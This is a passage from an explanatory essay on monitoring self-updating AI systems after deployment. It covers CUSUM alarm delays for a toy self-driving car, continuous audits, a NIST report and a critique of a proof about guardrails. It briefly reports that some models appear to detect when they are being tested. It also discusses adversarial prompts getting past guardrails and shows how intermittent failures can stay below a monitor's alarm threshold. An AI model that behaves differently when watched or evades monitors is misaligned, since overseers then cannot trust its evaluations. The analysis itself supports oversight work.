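3. Each clean stop subtracts 0.002, because clean stops are slightly less likely at the new rate. The score never goes below 0.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. This limits false alarms to about one per million stops.

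At the new rate the score rises by an average of 0.0013 per stop:

0.003 × ln(3) + 0.997 × ln(0.997 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0013

Dividing 13.8 by the unrounded figure gives a delay of roughly 10,600 stops, about 32 of which fail. At the old failure rate about 11 would have failed, so the change caused about 21 of the failures. The test is close to optimal, so no other test with the same false-alarm rate could shorten the delay much.

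Larger changes are much easier to detect. The table assumes the maker has tuned the test to the size of the rise, although in practice the maker would have to guess that size.

| Failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to | Stops before the alarm | Failures before the alarm | Time for one car at ten stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 36,000 | 71 | 10 years |
| 0.3 percent | 10,600 | 32 | 3 years |
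| 1 percent | 980 | 10 | 14 weeks |
| 10 percent | 38 | 4 | 4 days |

A fleet of 10,000 identical cars makes 10,600 stops in about two and a half hours, so pooled monitoring works well for a locked model. A self-updating car has to rely on its own stops, so its monitor takes three years to detect a threefold rise. By then, learning will have replaced the version that caused the rise many times over.

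Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only modestly, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 stops, a hundred times as many, reduces the delay by only a third, to about 7,100 stops and 21 failures. The fleet would then have ten false alarms a day instead of one every ten days, and the people who receive them would probably start to ignore them.

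These delays assume that somebody sees and records every failure at once. If drivers report only half of the overruns, the delay doubles to about 21,300 stops, with 64 failures. Late reports can be far worse for a large fleet. If reports take 30 days to reach the maker, the 10,000 cars will have about 9,000 failures in the meantime.

The starting rate may also be wrong. After 3,000 clean stops, the toy car's failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent, but it could be 0.01 percent. It could then rise ninefold without reaching the 0.1 percent that the monitor treats as normal.

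### Monitoring without immediate labels

For the toy car, a label is a record of whether a stop succeeded. Many systems get labels late or never, so their operators look for signs of trouble that don't require labels.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of snowy roads | Conditions that the tests did not cover | Worn tires, which leave the camera's picture unchanged |
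| Outputs, such as the average braking distance | θ at 0.255 in April | A wrong change that looks like a sensible response to winter |
| The system's own confidence | Unfamiliar inputs | Errors that it has learned to make confidently |
| Disagreement between two sensors | A fault in one of them | A fault that affects both, such as fog |

Input monitoring can be fast because the events it counts are common. If snowy stops rise from 1 percent of the total to 10 percent, the same kind of test detects the change after about 96 stops, or ten days for one car, without requiring any car to overrun a line. But a shift in inputs doesn't show that the car is failing. It may already have learned to handle snow, and an operator who stopped it whenever its inputs shifted would lose the benefit of its learning. Letting a failing car keep driving because its inputs look normal is more dangerous. If the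 car has learned from a faulty sensor that ice offers good grip, its inputs may still look normal for January, and its confidence may be high.

Checking a random sample of stops by hand gives real labels with less work, but it slows detection in proportion. If people check 1 percent of the fleet's stops, they need more than a million stops to collect 10,600 labels, and about 3,200 of those stops will fail. Checking the most suspicious stops instead would shorten the wait, but only if the failure affects the signal used to choose them.

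### Continuous audits and open problems

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), known as TS 104 008, describes how an organization could run this kind of monitoring as a formal audit. ETSI, one of the European Union's three recognized standards organizations, published it in January. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data.

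Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains the procedure. The provider collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, customers and its own policies, and turns them into risks, measurements and thresholds that software can check. Assessment cycles then start on a schedule or after an event such as a model update, data drift or a drop in performance. In each cycle, software gathers logs, test results, model parameters and data samples, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The cycle after a repair measures whether the repair worked. The records also name the people responsible for each system's risks.

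A provider can assess itself, give outside auditors access to its evidence, or supply that evidence to a certification body. The last option could produce a certificate that depends on the system's current behavior, which is closer to continual assurance than anything in the approval rules for aircraft or weapons. But the provider manages the step that turns requirements into thresholds, so a certifier would have to examine that step as closely as the results.

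More frequent audits don't produce evidence any faster. If the toy car updated θ after every trip, each trip could start a new cycle, but there would be only a few stops by the current version to assess. ETSI's two worked examples are a support-ticket assistant that must not leak personal data and a system that forecasts demand. Neither can cause a collision, and both can produce many checkable records.

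In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found broad agreement that AI systems need monitoring after deployment, partly because laboratory tests can't reproduce real use and some models appear to detect when someone is testing them, but methods and standards were much less settled.

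Participants questioned whether operators had established a performance baseline, and wanted agreed thresholds for corrective action. They said good labels were scarce, and the literature describes labels as often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant said it is often unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. Without a plan, the last column of the toy car's assurance case would be blank. The study reports opinions and published work and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. However, these gaps match the parts of continual assurance that DARPA left to its researchers.

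One participant asked how monitoring for drift changes when the loop between monitoring and intervention gets tighter, and a self-updating system has the tightest loop. Suppose the toy car learns something wrong and fails at 0.3 percent of stops for 2,000 stops, then corrects itself and drives normally for 3,000. Each bad period raises the CUSUM score by about 2.6, far below the alarm threshold of 13.8, and the normal period brings it back down. The car could repeat this for years without an alarm, although its average failure rate would be 0.18 percent, almost double the limit.

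### The proof behind NIST's advice

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supports replacing a "one and done" model of security with continuous monitoring and updating. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from producing forbidden content, and an adversarial prompt is a request worded to get past them. If so, that would be a strong reason to distrust any approval that relies on fixed guardrails.

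The argument in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, rests on three premises:

- An organization's policy divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words.
- A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
- Guardrails are checkers of this kind.

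Vassilev then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. A very short program can output one letter repeated a million times, while a random string of the same length needs a program about as long as the string itself. Gregory Chaitin studied statements like these, and Vassilev adapts his 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

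Suppose a checker could verify one of these statements for n = 1,000,000. A program could go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and then output the prompt. Writing down n takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000, a program of 10,020 bits outputs a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any such statement once n is large enough, although infinitely many of them are true.

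The result concerns the length of programs. A filter can decide whether a prompt is forbidden without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the result. For example, a filter that searches for the word "bomb" perfectly enforces a policy that forbids every prompt containing that word. It blocks all the forbidden prompts, including the infinitely many whose shortest program nobody can prove to be long.

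The search program is also a problem because it goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so it needs a routine of fixed length that recognizes them. That routine would be a perfect filter, which the proof's conclusion says can't exist. A version of the theorem for systems that accept only prompts of limited length has another gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify it as satisfying the theorem, even though the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

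A defender could plausibly reply that real policies forbid meanings rather than words, and that nobody can write a perfect filter for meaning. Vassilev discusses how ambiguous language defeats filters, and cites a public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. But this evidence is empirical and would be just as persuasive without the theorem.

Even a valid proof wouldn't be a reason to update the guardrails, because the updated set would still be finite and the theorem would apply to it too. Vassilev argues separately that updates "may be effective" because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. NIST also recommends that defenders have their own testers search for new attacks, and that they plan to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is sensible advice for defending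 against attackers, but the toy car's θ can go wrong without one.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. This limit bears more directly on approval before use, when a gatekeeper must decide from a program's code whether it will ever perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists but have never proved it, so nobody can certify the program today.

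Monitoring a program as it runs will catch any violation of a prohibition like this, but it can never prove that the program won't violate it later. Some requirements are even harder to monitor. If a program's published output must never depend on a secret, monitoring can't always confirm even a violation, because an output that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow.

The theorem describes the worst case and gives no probability of harm. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was not typical. A time limit also makes every requirement checkable, although for some programs the check must run for nearly the whole limit. Engineers can still approve systems with rules that reject some safe designs, as a fixed range on θ does. The theorem is a reason to keep monitoring a system after approval, but the monitor confirms the violation only after the safe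 is open.

### Harm before the alarm

The main objection to continual assurance is that a monitor that counts failures can raise an alarm only after failures have happened. Defenders of continual assurance reply that a maker can release a new version to a few cars first and have cars fall back to a safe state when an alarm sounds. Suppose 10,000 cars each make ten stops a day, a new version fails in 0.3 percent of stops, and the maker takes three days to confirm an alarm and withdraw the version.

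| Release | Time to collect 10,600 stops | Failures before the alarm | Failures during the three-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cars | 2.5 hours | 32 | 900 |
| 100 cars first | 11 days | 32 | 9 |

Staged release limits the damage done while people respond to a problem, which is most of the damage in this example. It doesn't reduce the number of failures needed to detect the problem.

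Starting with a few cars also delays good updates. Suppose the old version fails on every snowy stop, each car makes one such stop a day, and the new version fixes the problem. Holding the new version back from 9,900 cars for 11 days then allows more than 100,000 overruns. Starting with a few cars makes sense when the current version is tolerable, but if it is failing badly, the maker may do better to release the new version widely.

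The fallback has to suit the conditions at the time of the alarm. Restoring the factory θ of 0.073 is safe in April, but in January it would send the car through the line at 42 kilometers per hour. A lower speed limit or a handover to the driver may be safer than restoring the version with the best test record. Stopping isn't always safe either, so engineers need to prepare more than one response.

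Counting events that come before harm better answers the objection. If the car has a runtime override, the monitor can track how often the override steps in. Suppose interventions rise from 1 in 100 stops to 3 in 100. CUSUM would detect this after about 1,050 stops, a tenth of the delay for failures, and if the override works, no car will have overrun a line. One car would still need about 15 weeks to make that many stops. The count would also miss any harm that the override doesn't cover, and it would rise without a new fault if the learner had come to rely on the override.

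How many failures an operator can accept depends on the job. If the waste sorter that uses Teledyne's algorithm makes 32 mistakes, some bottles end up on the wrong pile. A single mistake by a weapon that selects its own targets could be fatal, so monitoring such a weapon can't replace testing it before fielding.

When each car learns on its own, a bad lesson affects only that car. The maker can still pool the cars' records to check whether the learning procedure tends to go wrong, for example in the first weeks of spring. Pooling would reveal a common fault quickly, but averaging would hide a fault peculiar to one car. If cars shared what they learned, as DARPA proposed in ShELL, a bad lesson could spread to other cars, so the maker would have to release each shared lesson in stages, like any other update.
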